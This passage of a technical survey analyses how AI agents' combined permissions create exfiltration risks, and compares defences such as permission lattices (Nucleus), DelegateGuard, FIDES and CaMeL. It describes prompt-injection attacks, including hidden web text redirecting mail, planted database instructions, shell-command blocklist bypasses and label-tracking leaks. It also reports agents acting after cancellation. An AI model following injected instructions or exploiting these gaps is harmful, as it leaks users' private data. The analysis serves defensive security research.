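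Spera's guarantee for greedy selection fails for the same reason. The greedy method repeatedly adds whichever permission enlarges the closure most, and Spera states that it always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose u₁ and u₂ jointly yield ten new permissions but separately yield none, while v₁ and v₂ each yield one. If the system may add two permissions, the greedy method picks v₁ and v₂ and gains four permissions, including the two it added. Picking u₁ and u₂ would have gained twelve, so the greedy method achieves only a third of the best possible gain. Increasing the number of permissions that u₁ and u₂ jointly yield can make this ratio arbitrarily small.

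The framework also includes a false lemma about the *near-miss frontier*, the set of permissions that would complete a rule whose other requirements an agent already meets. The lemma states that every permission an agent could safely gain, and doesn't already have, lies on this frontier. In the finance example, an agent with {L} can safely gain D, but D appears in no rule and so isn't on the frontier. The lemma fails even in the three-element example, where an agent with no permissions can safely gain u₁, but the only rule that includes u₁ also requires u₂. The proof assumes that a closure can grow only when a rule applies, but the added permission itself also enlarges the closure.

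This lemma supports the claim that an "audit surface" covers everything an agent can safely acquire. The surface also includes a list of permissions ranked by gain, so D may appear if that list is long enough, but the lemma can't guarantee it. An administrator who wants a complete list can add each candidate permission to the agent's set and compute the closure. The errors don't affect the closure procedure or the counterexample to merging.

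### Evidence from real tools

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) searched for dangerous pairs among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Their scanner looked in each skill's code and description for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and checked the results against ten forbidden patterns. On their own, 869 skills matched a pattern. The other 651 form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of these pairs matched a pattern when the two skills were combined. The most common pattern was reading files and sending data over the network.

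Most of the matches were false alarms. Two language models and then a person examined 200 of them. After adjusting for how common each pattern was, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). If a pair's matches are either all real or all false, this implies that about 4% of the pairs, or some 8,600, are risky. A scanner that examines one skill at a time would miss them all, because each skill passes by itself.

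Checking pairs of capabilities is enough for these ten patterns. Three of them require three capabilities, but each of those contains a two-capability pattern, so every minimal unsafe set has two members. The eight capabilities don't include exposure to untrusted content, so the patterns forbid more than Willison's trifecta does. They flag a file reader combined with a network tool even when no attacker can influence the agent.

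Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would use a dangerous combination. They chose pairs of skills that together could download and run a program, and asked models directly to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued every command in the sequence in 36 of 39 trials. In a smaller rerun, Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, and Opus 4.7 issued the download command in eight of nine trials but never tried to run the file. Six models from other companies complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair.

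Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination of skills determines what an agent can do, but whether the agent does it depends on the model. That seems right, but their experiment could hardly have shown an effect of the skills. The Claude models had a shell in every trial, so they could download and run a program without any skill, and the other six models had no working tools.

Testing whole applications also finds many flaws that involve several tools. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) presents an automated tester that looks for ways for an attacker's text to enter through one tool and reach a sensitive operation in another. It found 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of 20 popular agents, which had 998 tools between them according to *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026). Of these vulnerabilities, 302 (83%) required more than one tool. The proportion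 among all flaws in these agents may be lower, because the tester is designed to find chains. Still, reviewing each tool by itself would have missed most of the flaws the tester found.

### Separation of duty and the Chinese Wall

Organisations restricted combinations of permissions long before they had AI agents. *Separation of duty* divides a sensitive transaction so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, one clerk adds new suppliers and another approves payments. The static version of the rule bars anyone from holding both permissions, which makes the pair a forbidden combination with two members. The dynamic version lets a person hold both but not use both on the same transaction.

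The rule protects a company because two clerks are less likely to commit fraud together than one is to commit it alone. Two agents offer less protection because they may run on the same model and read the same malicious page, and then whatever deceives one will probably deceive the other.

David Brewer and Michael Nash published the *Chinese Wall* policy in 1989. It groups a consultancy's clients into classes of competitors. A consultant may begin with any client, but after opening one bank's files, they may not open a competing bank's. Brewer and Nash argued that the Bell–LaPadula model could not represent this policy correctly because its labels fix what each person may read, while a consultant's permissions depend on their earlier choices.

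Sandhu disagreed and constructed a lattice for the policy. Each label has one position for each class of competitors, which either names a client or stays empty. With two banks, A and B, and two oil companies, X and Y, there are 3 × 3 = 9 such labels, plus the top label that no user is cleared for, which marks mixtures of competitors' data:

[A, –] ∨ [–, X] = [A, X]

[A, –] ∨ [B, –] = top.

Under Brewer and Nash's rule for writing, a consultant who had read two clients' files could no longer write anything. Sandhu attributed this problem to their treating users and programs alike. In Sandhu's version, a consultant's clearance starts at the bottom and rises with each choice of client, but each program the consultant runs keeps a fixed label. The consultant can therefore keep writing by running a separate program for each client.

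Sandhu's construction works, although Brewer and Nash were right that a fixed clearance isn't enough. The lattice determines which mixtures are acceptable. The consultant can make the first choice freely because the clearance can change, and that change happens outside the lattice.

The same device can turn the 26 safe permission sets into a lattice. A new top element, meaning "refuse", is the join of any two sets whose union is unsafe, so every merge has a well-defined result. But the top of a lattice is the identity for meet, so intersecting it with any set returns that set. If a program merges {L, W} with {S}, gets the top, and then intersects it with a ceiling of {D}, the result is {D}, a permission that neither agent held. To prevent this, the program has to treat "refuse" as an error and stop.

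Agents also need the historical part of the Chinese Wall. Suppose an agent reads the ledger, gives up L, and then receives W and S. Both {L} and {W, S} are safe sets, but the ledger's contents are still in the conversation, and a malicious page could contain instructions to mail them out. A system should therefore treat L, C and W as held from their first use until the session ends. It can stop counting S when it withdraws that permission, because the agent can no longer send anything.

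Meta permits one such change during a session. An agent may start with access to the web and external communication, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal data. In the telephone company example, when an agent tries to join, Spera's check considers only the permissions of the agents still present, not those of agents that have left. If the billing agent leaves, the payment agent may enter, even though billing data may remain in the session.

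### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to check the merged set whenever a tool or agent joins, and to refuse the addition if the set's closure is unsafe. Wang and colleagues built a check that runs when a user installs a skill and takes less than a millisecond. Such a check is only as reliable as its list of rules, and a refusal leaves the user to decide what to give up. A repair that removes permissions must remove at least one from every minimal unsafe set. If an agent requests all five finance permissions, removing either W or S is enough, but an agent that keeps both must lose L and C. A system can also keep the whole set and require a person's approval for the dangerous action, which adds an obligation instead of removing a permission.

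A second approach adds forbidden combinations to the policy language. In *AGENTCAP*, a policy author assigns permissions to groups and writes `deny_combination` rules that name groups an agent may not hold together. Before it issues a token, the policy engine checks whether the new permission would complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in that session. A separate analyser examines the policy before deployment. In a customer service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the prerequisites for deletion conflicted with a forbidden combination.

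This language can't express the trifecta exactly. If a rule names more than two groups, the compiler expands it into a ban on every pair of groups. With the groups {L, C}, {W} and {S}, an agent may then hold permissions from at most one group, with or without D. That leaves 12 safe sets instead of 26. The expanded rule bans every pair of properties that Meta allows, so an agent can't compare the ledger with public price lists even if it sends nothing.

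The outcome also depends on the order of requests, because an agent that obtains either W or L can't then obtain the other. Token expiry could create a gap in the check. AGENTCAP's tokens are short-lived, and in one example policy payment tokens last 30 seconds. If the check ignores expired tokens, an agent could read the ledger, wait for that token to expire and then obtain outside mail.

On AgentDojo, AGENTCAP reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. These results don't isolate the effect of blocking forbidden combinations, because AGENTCAP also runs other checks, such as whether a payment's recipient comes from trusted text. In a separate controlled scenario, AGENTCAP blocked both forbidden combinations that were attempted.

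In *AeonBox*, Fonseca proposes a language in which policies can depend on what a session has read. Reading a private code repository marks the session as tainted, and the function that posts a public issue accepts only an untainted session. The agent writes a small program for each task, and a type checker rejects it before it runs if it breaks this rule. This prevents the leak regardless of when a token expires, but it also blocks harmless public posts after any private reading. Fonseca is seeking funding for the project and reports no measurements of how well agents work under it.

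*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* proposes intersecting the policies of all the tools in a chain. The intersection is safe if any one of the policies is safe. But if each policy listed only its own tool's permissions, the intersection for a ledger reader with {L} and a mail tool with {S} would be empty, and the chain could do nothing. The policies have to describe what may happen to the data instead. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attach such limits to each piece of data as it moves between tools.

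The remaining option is to split the work between agents. One finance agent could hold {L, C, D} and another {W, S}. Both sets are safe, and together they cover all five permissions. This works only if the second agent can't receive data from the first. If the first agent can pass on its drafts, the pair can leak the ledger, so it is safer to treat all agents that can exchange data as one agent and check the union of their permissions.

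That check is sometimes stricter than necessary, because the direction of the channel matters. The attack works only if hostile text reaches an agent with private data and the data then reaches an agent that can send it out. A one-way channel from the web agent to the finance agent allows only the first step. The finance agent could then use public prices in its drafts, although a malicious page might still corrupt the drafts. A letter to a supplier about a disputed invoice has to disclose some private information, so a person could review the draft and pass only the approved text to the agent that sends mail.

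## A formally verified permission lattice for agents: the Nucleus project

Nucleus is an open-source runtime for AI agents. When an agent's permissions form the lethal trifecta, Nucleus keeps all of them but requires a person to approve the step that sends data out. Its permission library, portcullis, builds this rule into the lattice operations, and the project has published machine-checked proofs about those operations. Nucleus is therefore a good case for judging a claim that agent permissions form a verified lattice.

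### Twelve operations at three levels

A portcullis permission set assigns one of three levels to each of twelve operations, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 combinations. The source file *capability.rs* orders the levels as `Never`, `LowRisk` and `Always`. `LowRisk` lets the agent use an operation without asking when the use is low-risk, and `Always` lets it use the operation for anything.

One permission set lies below another if its level for each of the twelve operations is no higher than the other's. The meet takes the lower level for each operation, and the join takes the higher. If a parent agent has `LowRisk` for writing files and its sub-agent requests `Always`, the meet gives the sub-agent `LowRisk`.

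These combinations form a lattice. Sets are ordered one operation at a time, so for any two sets, taking the lower level for each operation gives the greatest set below both, and taking the higher level gives the least set above both.

Each permission set also lists the operations that need a person's approval. As in a delegation chain, adding operations to this list lowers the set in the order, and the meet of two sets takes the union of their lists. The join takes the intersection. Adding the 2¹² possible lists raises the number of combinations to about 2.2 billion, which still form a lattice. Full permission sets also cover file paths, commands, budgets and time windows, but the argument below doesn't depend on them.

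### The approval step

The library sorts eight of the twelve operations into the three parts of the trifecta:

| Part | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| Private data | read files, search for file names, search file contents |
| Untrusted content | search the web, fetch web pages |
| Outgoing channel | push code to a remote repository, create a pull request, run shell commands |
| None | write files, edit files, commit code, manage sub-agents' environments |

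A function called ν (nu) checks whether the agent has `LowRisk` or higher for at least one operation in each of the first three rows. If so, ν adds an approval obligation for every outgoing operation the agent may use, without changing the levels. According to portcullis' *Security Policy*, a malicious permission file can't switch this rule off. Doing so requires a build with the library's testing feature.

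The rule applies to 82% of the possible combinations of levels. At least one private-data operation is available in 3³ − 1 = 26 of the 27 ways to set those operations' levels. The same count gives 8 for untrusted content and 26 for outgoing channels. The other four operations can have any levels and can be set in 3⁴ = 81 ways, so the rule applies to 26 × 8 × 26 × 81 = 438,048 combinations. The library's default levels are one of these combinations, since they allow reading files, fetching web pages and creating pull requests.

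### Two claims that cannot both hold

The documentation for version 1.0.0, portcullis' *Lattice Guard*, lists three properties of ν:

- It is idempotent: ν(ν(x)) = ν(x).
- It is deflationary, meaning that it never adds authority: ν(x) ≤ x.
- It preserves meets: ν(x ∧ y) = ν(x) ∧ ν(y).

But in a project overview dated March 2026, Nucleus reports that its proofs found a counterexample showing that ν is not monotone.

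Any operation that preserves meets is monotone. Suppose y ≤ x. Then x ∧ y = y, so

ν(y) = ν(x ∧ y) = ν(x) ∧ ν(y) ≤ ν(x).

A counterexample to monotonicity is therefore also a counterexample to preserving meets. The project is named after a mathematical operation called a nucleus, and nLab's reference entry *nucleus* lists monotonicity as a consequence of the definition. A standard nucleus moves elements up the order and ν moves them down, but the argument above works for both.

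A small case shows what goes wrong. Let x allow reading files, fetching web pages and pushing code, and let y allow only reading and pushing. Neither requires any approvals yet. If each permission set is written as a pair, with the allowed operations first and the required approvals second, then

ν(x) = ({read, fetch, push}, {push})

ν(y) = ({read, push}, ∅).

Although y ≤ x, ν(y) is not below ν(x), because ν(x) requires approval for pushing and ν(y) doesn't. Narrowing x to y takes away web access and, with it, the approval requirement. The two sides of the meet equation also differ:

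ν(x ∧ y) = ({read, push}, ∅)

ν(x) ∧ ν(y) = ({read, push}, {push}).

This happens because a larger set of operations can require more approvals, and more approvals count as less authority. The function can therefore lower the authority of a larger set while leaving a smaller one unchanged.

Some violations of monotonicity come only from the way the library compares obligations. If z allows reading and fetching, ν(z) is not below ν(x) either, because z has no approval requirement for pushing. But z doesn't allow pushing, so the missing requirement is harmless. Comparing obligations only for operations that an agent may use would fix this case, but not the case of y, which allows pushing code without approval.

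### The effect on combining policies

The library applies ν as part of its meet. Its quick-start example builds a permission set that allows reading, fetching and pushing, takes the meet of the set with itself, and checks that the result requires approval for pushing. A true meet would return the set unchanged. Yet the portcullis README lists a ∧ a = a among the laws that its property tests verify on many generated inputs.

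Write x ⊓ y for ν(x ∧ y), the meet followed by the approval step. Then x ⊓ x = ν(x), which differs from x whenever ν adds an obligation. So ⊓ is not idempotent on sets that haven't yet been through ν. It isn't associative on them either:

(x ⊓ x) ⊓ y = ({read, push}, {push})

x ⊓ (x ⊓ y) = ({read, push}, ∅).

In the first line, combining x with itself adds the approval requirement before y removes web access, and later meets keep it. In the second, y removes web access first, so ν never adds the requirement. Two services could therefore combine the same three policies and get different results for whether the agent may push code without asking.

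The levels, the order on obligations and the trigger in this calculation match the source code in *capability.rs*. The claim that the full meet also applies ν is based on the library's documentation and quick-start example, not on the meet's source code. The property tests could pass despite the failure if they compare only levels, or if they generate only sets to which ν has already been applied.

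Both laws hold again once ν has been applied to every input. A set is *processed* if ν leaves it unchanged. If P and Q are processed and their ordinary meet, P ∧ Q, allows all three parts of the trifecta, then P allows all three too. Because P is processed, it already requires approval for each of its outgoing operations. The meet keeps those requirements and adds no operations, so ν leaves it unchanged. On processed sets, ⊓ is therefore the ordinary meet, which is idempotent and associative.

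A system using this design should therefore apply ν to each policy before combining it with others. In Nucleus's description of its runtime, permission states go through ν and only become tighter after creation.

### Why the approval step cannot be monotone

**Proposition.** If a monotone, deflationary operation ν on a lattice leaves P and Q unchanged, it also leaves P ∨ Q unchanged.

*Proof.* Since P ≤ P ∨ Q, monotonicity gives P = ν(P) ≤ ν(P ∨ Q). Similarly, Q ≤ ν(P ∨ Q). So ν(P ∨ Q) is an upper bound of P and Q, and since P ∨ Q is their least upper bound, P ∨ Q ≤ ν(P ∨ Q). Because ν is deflationary, ν(P ∨ Q) ≤ P ∨ Q, so the two are equal.

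An operation's *fixed points* are the elements it leaves unchanged. If the operation is also idempotent, every result it produces is a fixed point, so its possible results are closed under join.

As in the finance example, the safe sets are not closed under join. Suppose P allows reading and fetching, Q allows pushing, and neither requires approvals. Both are safe, so ν leaves them unchanged. Their join allows all three operations without approval, so ν must change it, and by the proposition ν can't be monotone.

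Blocking the outgoing operation instead of requiring approval would lead to the same problem. In the earlier case, x would lose the push permission and become {read, fetch}, while y would keep it, so the result for y would still not lie below the result for x. The problem arises for any deflationary rule that leaves every safe set unchanged and changes every unsafe one, whenever two safe sets can have an unsafe union.

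A designer could make the step monotone by requiring approval for all outgoing operations in every permission set. This adds the same obligations everywhere, so it preserves the order and the meets. But it would also change some safe sets. For example, a coding agent with no access to outside material would need approval for every shell command.

The fixed-point argument also undermines the library's description of its safe configurations as a "quotient lattice". Under the documented order, P and Q have no safe upper bound, because any set above both must allow reading and fetching, and must also allow pushing without approval, as Q does. The library could merge P and Q by returning ν(P ∨ Q), which allows all three operations but requires approval for pushing. That may be sensible, but the result isn't a join, because it is more restrictive than Q on pushing.

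The safe sets do have meets, which are enough for a delegation chain.

### When an approval can safely disappear

One possible defense of the project is that y shouldn't need approval, because an agent that can't fetch web pages is less exposed to malicious instructions, and unnecessary prompts make people more likely to approve requests without reading them. The `codegen` profile in Nucleus follows this reasoning. It lets an agent read files and run shell commands but gives it no web tools. According to the documentation, shell commands under this profile run without approval.

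This is a good defence of the rule. Permission sets are ordered by authority, but the need for approval depends on risk, and removing web access can reduce the risk of the remaining permissions. The claim that ν preserves meets still fails, but a designer may reasonably do without that property.

The defence works best for an agent that never had web access, because anything an agent has already read stays in its conversation. Nucleus therefore keeps a separate record of each session's exposure to private data, untrusted content and outgoing channels. This exposure can only increase, so an agent that has read a web page still counts as exposed after it loses the web tool.

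An agent with permission set x might fetch a page and pass its text to a sub-agent with permission set y. If the sub-agent starts with a clean record, it could act on malicious text and push code without approval. Taking the meet of y with the parent's processed set ν(x) prevents this, because the sub-agent inherits the approval requirement. The library's guarantee that a delegated set always lies below its parent's also requires the meet, since ({read, push}, ∅) is not below ν(x).

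Agents that share a workspace without delegating to each other have no such inherited requirement. The March 2026 README for Nucleus describes a mechanism for sharing exposure records between agents, but version 1.0 contained only the mechanism's interface.

### What the proofs establish

In March 2026, Nucleus reported 297 proofs in Verus, which uses an automated solver to check properties of Rust code. The project later replaced Verus with Kani, which tests a property for every input within set bounds, and Lean, a proof assistant. Its documentation from June 2026 lists 113 Kani checks and about 277 Lean theorems. Nucleus' *Verified Claims* lists 159 Kani checks and thirteen operations instead of twelve. The extra operation would raise the number of level combinations to 1,594,323.

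The proofs cover the lattice laws for permission levels and the rules for combining data labels. For example, combining any data with data from a hostile source produces data labeled hostile. The proofs also show that the permission levels form a *Heyting algebra*, meaning that for any two levels a and b, there is a greatest level whose meet with a is at or below b.

Mathematicians already knew that ordered levels combined in this way have these properties, and one of the Lean proofs just checks all 27 ways to choose three levels. The proofs add evidence that the code implements the operations correctly. Nucleus also runs them when developers change the code, and *Verified Claims* states that a change that breaks a proof cannot reach the main version.

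The discovery that ν isn't monotone is probably the best evidence that this work is useful, because the project reports its tests missed the problem. But Nucleus hasn't corrected all its documents. The June documentation reports the counterexample, yet its formal methods plan still lists monotonicity as a law of ν to prove, and a checklist marks "ν laws proven in CI" as done. The March README lists ν as proven both monotone and meet-preserving.

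No correct proof could establish either property for the function and order that the library documents, but a proof could succeed for a different order. For example, if the order compared only levels and ignored obligations, ν would change nothing and would trivially preserve both the order and meets. Someone assessing the project therefore has to read the exact theorem, including which order it uses.

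The word "monotone" can also mislead because Nucleus uses it for changes over time. A session's exposure never decreases, and the README reports a proof that once the guard denies an operation, it stays denied for the rest of the session. Both properties can hold even though ν doesn't preserve the order on permission sets.

### Tool classification and the running system

The proofs assume that tools are classified correctly, but a misclassified tool can defeat the approval rule. The trigger counts shell commands only as an outgoing channel, even though an unrestricted shell can supply the whole trifecta by itself. Nucleus's own scanner for Claude Code settings does account for this and reports an agent with an unrestricted shell as a critical risk.

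This matters for the `codegen` profile, whose safety depends on having no route to the web. The profile is meant to run in a small virtual machine without network access. In local mode, which the project recommends only for trusted code, nothing isolates the network. An agent with this profile might then use a shell command to fetch a page, and ν would add no approval requirement. Rules that block particular commands could help, but according to the March README, indirect commands such as `bash -c 'curl ...'` can bypass them.

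Developers can add operations beyond the core twelve, and these take part in meets and joins, but the trigger in *capability.rs* ignores them and its approval list can't name them. If a company added outside mail as a new operation, the trigger would count only two parts of the trifecta for a finance agent with file reading, web access and mail, and ν would add no approval requirement. The developer would have to write an extra constraint or map the mail tool to one of the existing outgoing operations. Property tests, not formal proofs, cover the lattice laws for added operations.

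*Verified Claims* states that the proofs don't establish that the system labels data correctly or that the thirteen operations suit a particular use. It also lists 146 places where two components access files, start programs or use the network without going through the verified enforcement layer. A permission check still covers these operations, but a bug in the surrounding code could cause an action that no policy had approved. Developers can also call a method that checks permission levels but skips obligation checks and data-flow tracking.

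According to the March README, the runtime was tested but not yet "battle-hardened", and the version that uses virtual machines had not been deployed in production. By June 2026, the project had put two demonstrations online: a game in which players try to get data past its permission lattice, and a browser demonstration of its verifier for signed records. The project's hosted verification and identity services were ready to deploy but not publicly available.

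## Labelling data as well as limiting tools

An agent that may read the ledger (L) and send outside mail (S) can mail out the ledger without exceeding its permissions. To prevent this, information-flow systems also label the data and check the labels before any data leaves the system.

### What narrowing permissions can and can't stop

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, tested how far narrowing alone can go. In their system, each agent holds a capability that lists its holder, its purpose, the operations and data labels it covers, and its *sinks*, the destinations it may send to. An agent can pass on only a narrower capability, and cancelling one cancels everything derived from it. A monitor outside the model checks every action. They prove a limit on all monitors of this kind:

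**Proposition.** Suppose a monitor bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and delegation chain, and ignores the content and amount of the data. Then for every sink that the monitor authorises and an attacker can observe, some permitted execution sends secret content to that sink.

*Proof.* Take a harmless message that the monitor permits to this sink. Replace its content with a secret and change nothing else. The monitor receives the same inputs and makes the same decision, so the attacker can read the secret.

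The experiments fit this result. In 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority, an unrestricted system leaked 18 times and DelegateGuard three times. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt to reach an ungranted sink or to give a sub-agent extra authority. All three leaks came from a code review task, whose legitimate output is a comment that outsiders can read. A plain list of allowed sinks let through the same three leaks. In a separate test, that list also allowed ten actions that DelegateGuard refused. Five were by agents still working after their task was cancelled, and five sent the wrong data to an allowed sink.

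In complete workflows, DelegateGuard reduced the share of attacked runs that leaked from 73% to 20%, and agents finished every legitimate task. A monitor that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak, but agents completed only 20% of the legitimate tasks. DelegateGuard's protection also depends on how narrow the original grant is. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside address to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

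The proof changes the content of the message but keeps its label. An agent can always do this if it declares the labels itself, as the agents did in the 26 attacks. If a trusted program assigns the labels instead, a message computed from the ledger carries the ledger's label, and the monitor can refuse it. The proposition then covers only secrets whose label the policy already allows at that sink. The code review task involves such a secret, because its policy lets a report on an undisclosed vulnerability flow into a public comment. Better labelling can't fix that policy, so somebody has to decide which parts of the report may become public.

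### Labels in a running agent

A system that labels data works as follows:

1. When a tool returns data, label the data for secrecy and for integrity.
2. When the data enters the model's context, replace the context's label with the join of the old label and the new one.
3. Give everything the model writes the context's label, because the output may depend on anything the model has read.
4. Before each tool call, compare the labels of the call and its arguments with what the destination accepts.

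Suppose the finance agent holds {L, W, S}, where W is permission to fetch web pages. Data is labelled as either trusted or untrusted, and either public or internal. "Untrusted" and "internal" are the higher values, so a join can only move a label towards them. The agent may send outside mail if its context is trusted *or* if every recipient may read the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) uses this rule for tools that send data out.

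The user asks the agent to mail a supplier named Alice her balance, check the new price list on her website, and then mail her a revised balance.

| Step | Label of the context | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive the request | (trusted, public) | none needed |
| Read the ledger | (trusted, internal) | allow |
| Mail Alice the balance | (trusted, internal) | allow, because the context is trusted |
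| Fetch Alice's web page | (untrusted, internal) | allow |
| Mail Alice the revised balance | (untrusted, internal) | refuse |

The agent holds {L, W, S} throughout. The system allows the first message because only the user's request and the company's own records could have caused it. After the agent fetches the page, hidden text on it could have determined the recipient or the contents of the second message. The system refuses that message whether or not the page is malicious, so it also stops legitimate work.

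This mail rule allows more than a comparison with a single highest label would. It allows (trusted, internal) and (untrusted, public) but blocks their join, (untrusted, internal). As with the lethal trifecta, the system has to check the combination, because checking each source separately would have let the second message through.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES applies these steps and tries to keep the context's label low. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label secrecy with the set of people who may read the data. The label of a tool's result is

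label(call) ∨ label(arguments) ∨ label(data the tool read).

The system needs joins but never uses a meet, so its labels only have to form half a lattice, called a join-semilattice.

When a tool returns data whose label isn't at or below the context's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable. The model that plans the work sees only the variable's name, and the context's label stays where it was. Suppose the user wants a summary of a supplier's web page mailed to Alice:

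1. The planner fetches the page, and FIDES stores the text as `page_0`.
2. The planner asks a second, *quarantined* model, which has no tools, to summarise `page_0`. FIDES stores the answer as `summary_0`.
3. The planner calls the mail tool with Alice as the recipient and `summary_0` as the message. FIDES inserts the text just before the call runs.

The planner never reads the page, so the page can corrupt the summary but can't add a call or change the recipient. The call and the recipient are labelled trusted, and only the message body is labelled untrusted. A policy can use these labels, for example, to require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body.

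For some tasks, the planner needs a variable's contents. It can read them with a tool called `inspect`, which raises the context's label. It can also query the quarantined model for an answer of a limited type, such as yes or no. FIDES orders types by how much information they can carry, from Booleans to fixed lists of options to free text, and adds the type to the label. A policy may then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a consequential action, because the answer carries only one bit.

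Costa and colleagues prove that their label checks enforce *explicit secrecy*, which rules out forbidden direct flows of data. Someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may still learn something from the agent's choices. They argue that preventing this too would essentially mean banning every tool that writes public data once the agent has called a tool that may read a secret.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. However, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own mailbox doesn't have a list of the attacks it will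 face.

The percentages of tasks completed without an attack show the cost:

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the same checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. On the travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled variables badly, o1 raised FIDES's score from 41% to 68%. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

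### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from the same year, separates the planner from the data more strictly. A privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan in advance as a restricted Python program. An interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. Data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

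This keeps attackers from changing the plan, but they could still change the data it uses, such as the address in a correctly planned email. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains how CaMeL guards against this. The interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. Each tool has a policy, a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and these records, and returns "allow" or "deny".

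FIDES's planner chooses one action at a time and can open a variable if it accepts the higher label, while CaMeL's planner has to plan for every case before the first tool runs. CaMeL is therefore harder to use for a task like "do what this email asks", because the plan can't depend on instructions the planner never reads.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) states that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's security policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. The difference matters because without these policies, CaMeL protects the agent's plan but not the data passing through it.

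Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so it is open to the trick Denning took from Fenton, in which a skipped assignment reveals the secret. The other leak is in the loop that retries failed programs, which runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, and CaMeL doesn't track that bit. An attacker who can cause repeated attempts can recover the whole secret bit by bit.

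### The systems of 2026

**Prudentia**, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, gives the planner its data's labels and the policies its tools enforce, so the planner can avoid raising its own label unnecessarily. Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains ten errands, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

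Kolluri and colleagues measure how many tasks an agent finishes without any approval. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask about every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, while FIDES reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve every legitimate request and reject every attack, but people who see many prompts may not.

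On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browser agents, between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks diverted the basic agent from its task, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do.

**Multi-CaMeL** covers agents that call other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can be insecure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. In one test, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planner never received that instruction, but its program pasted the summary into a request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the summary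 as the user's own words and added the email to its plan. The text went from untrusted to trusted when it passed between agents, though no one had endorsed it.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it moves to another agent. To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting, with these attack success rates:

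| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These tests ran without security policies, so the results cover attacks on the plan but not leaks through planned calls. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 for those two models.

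**LLMbda**, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They give a machine-checked proof that inputs an observer isn't allowed to see can't affect the probabilities of what the observer sees, except through whether the program finishes. This property, a form of *noninterference*, covers programs that the model writes while running. An agent built in the language resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its checks always on, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off.

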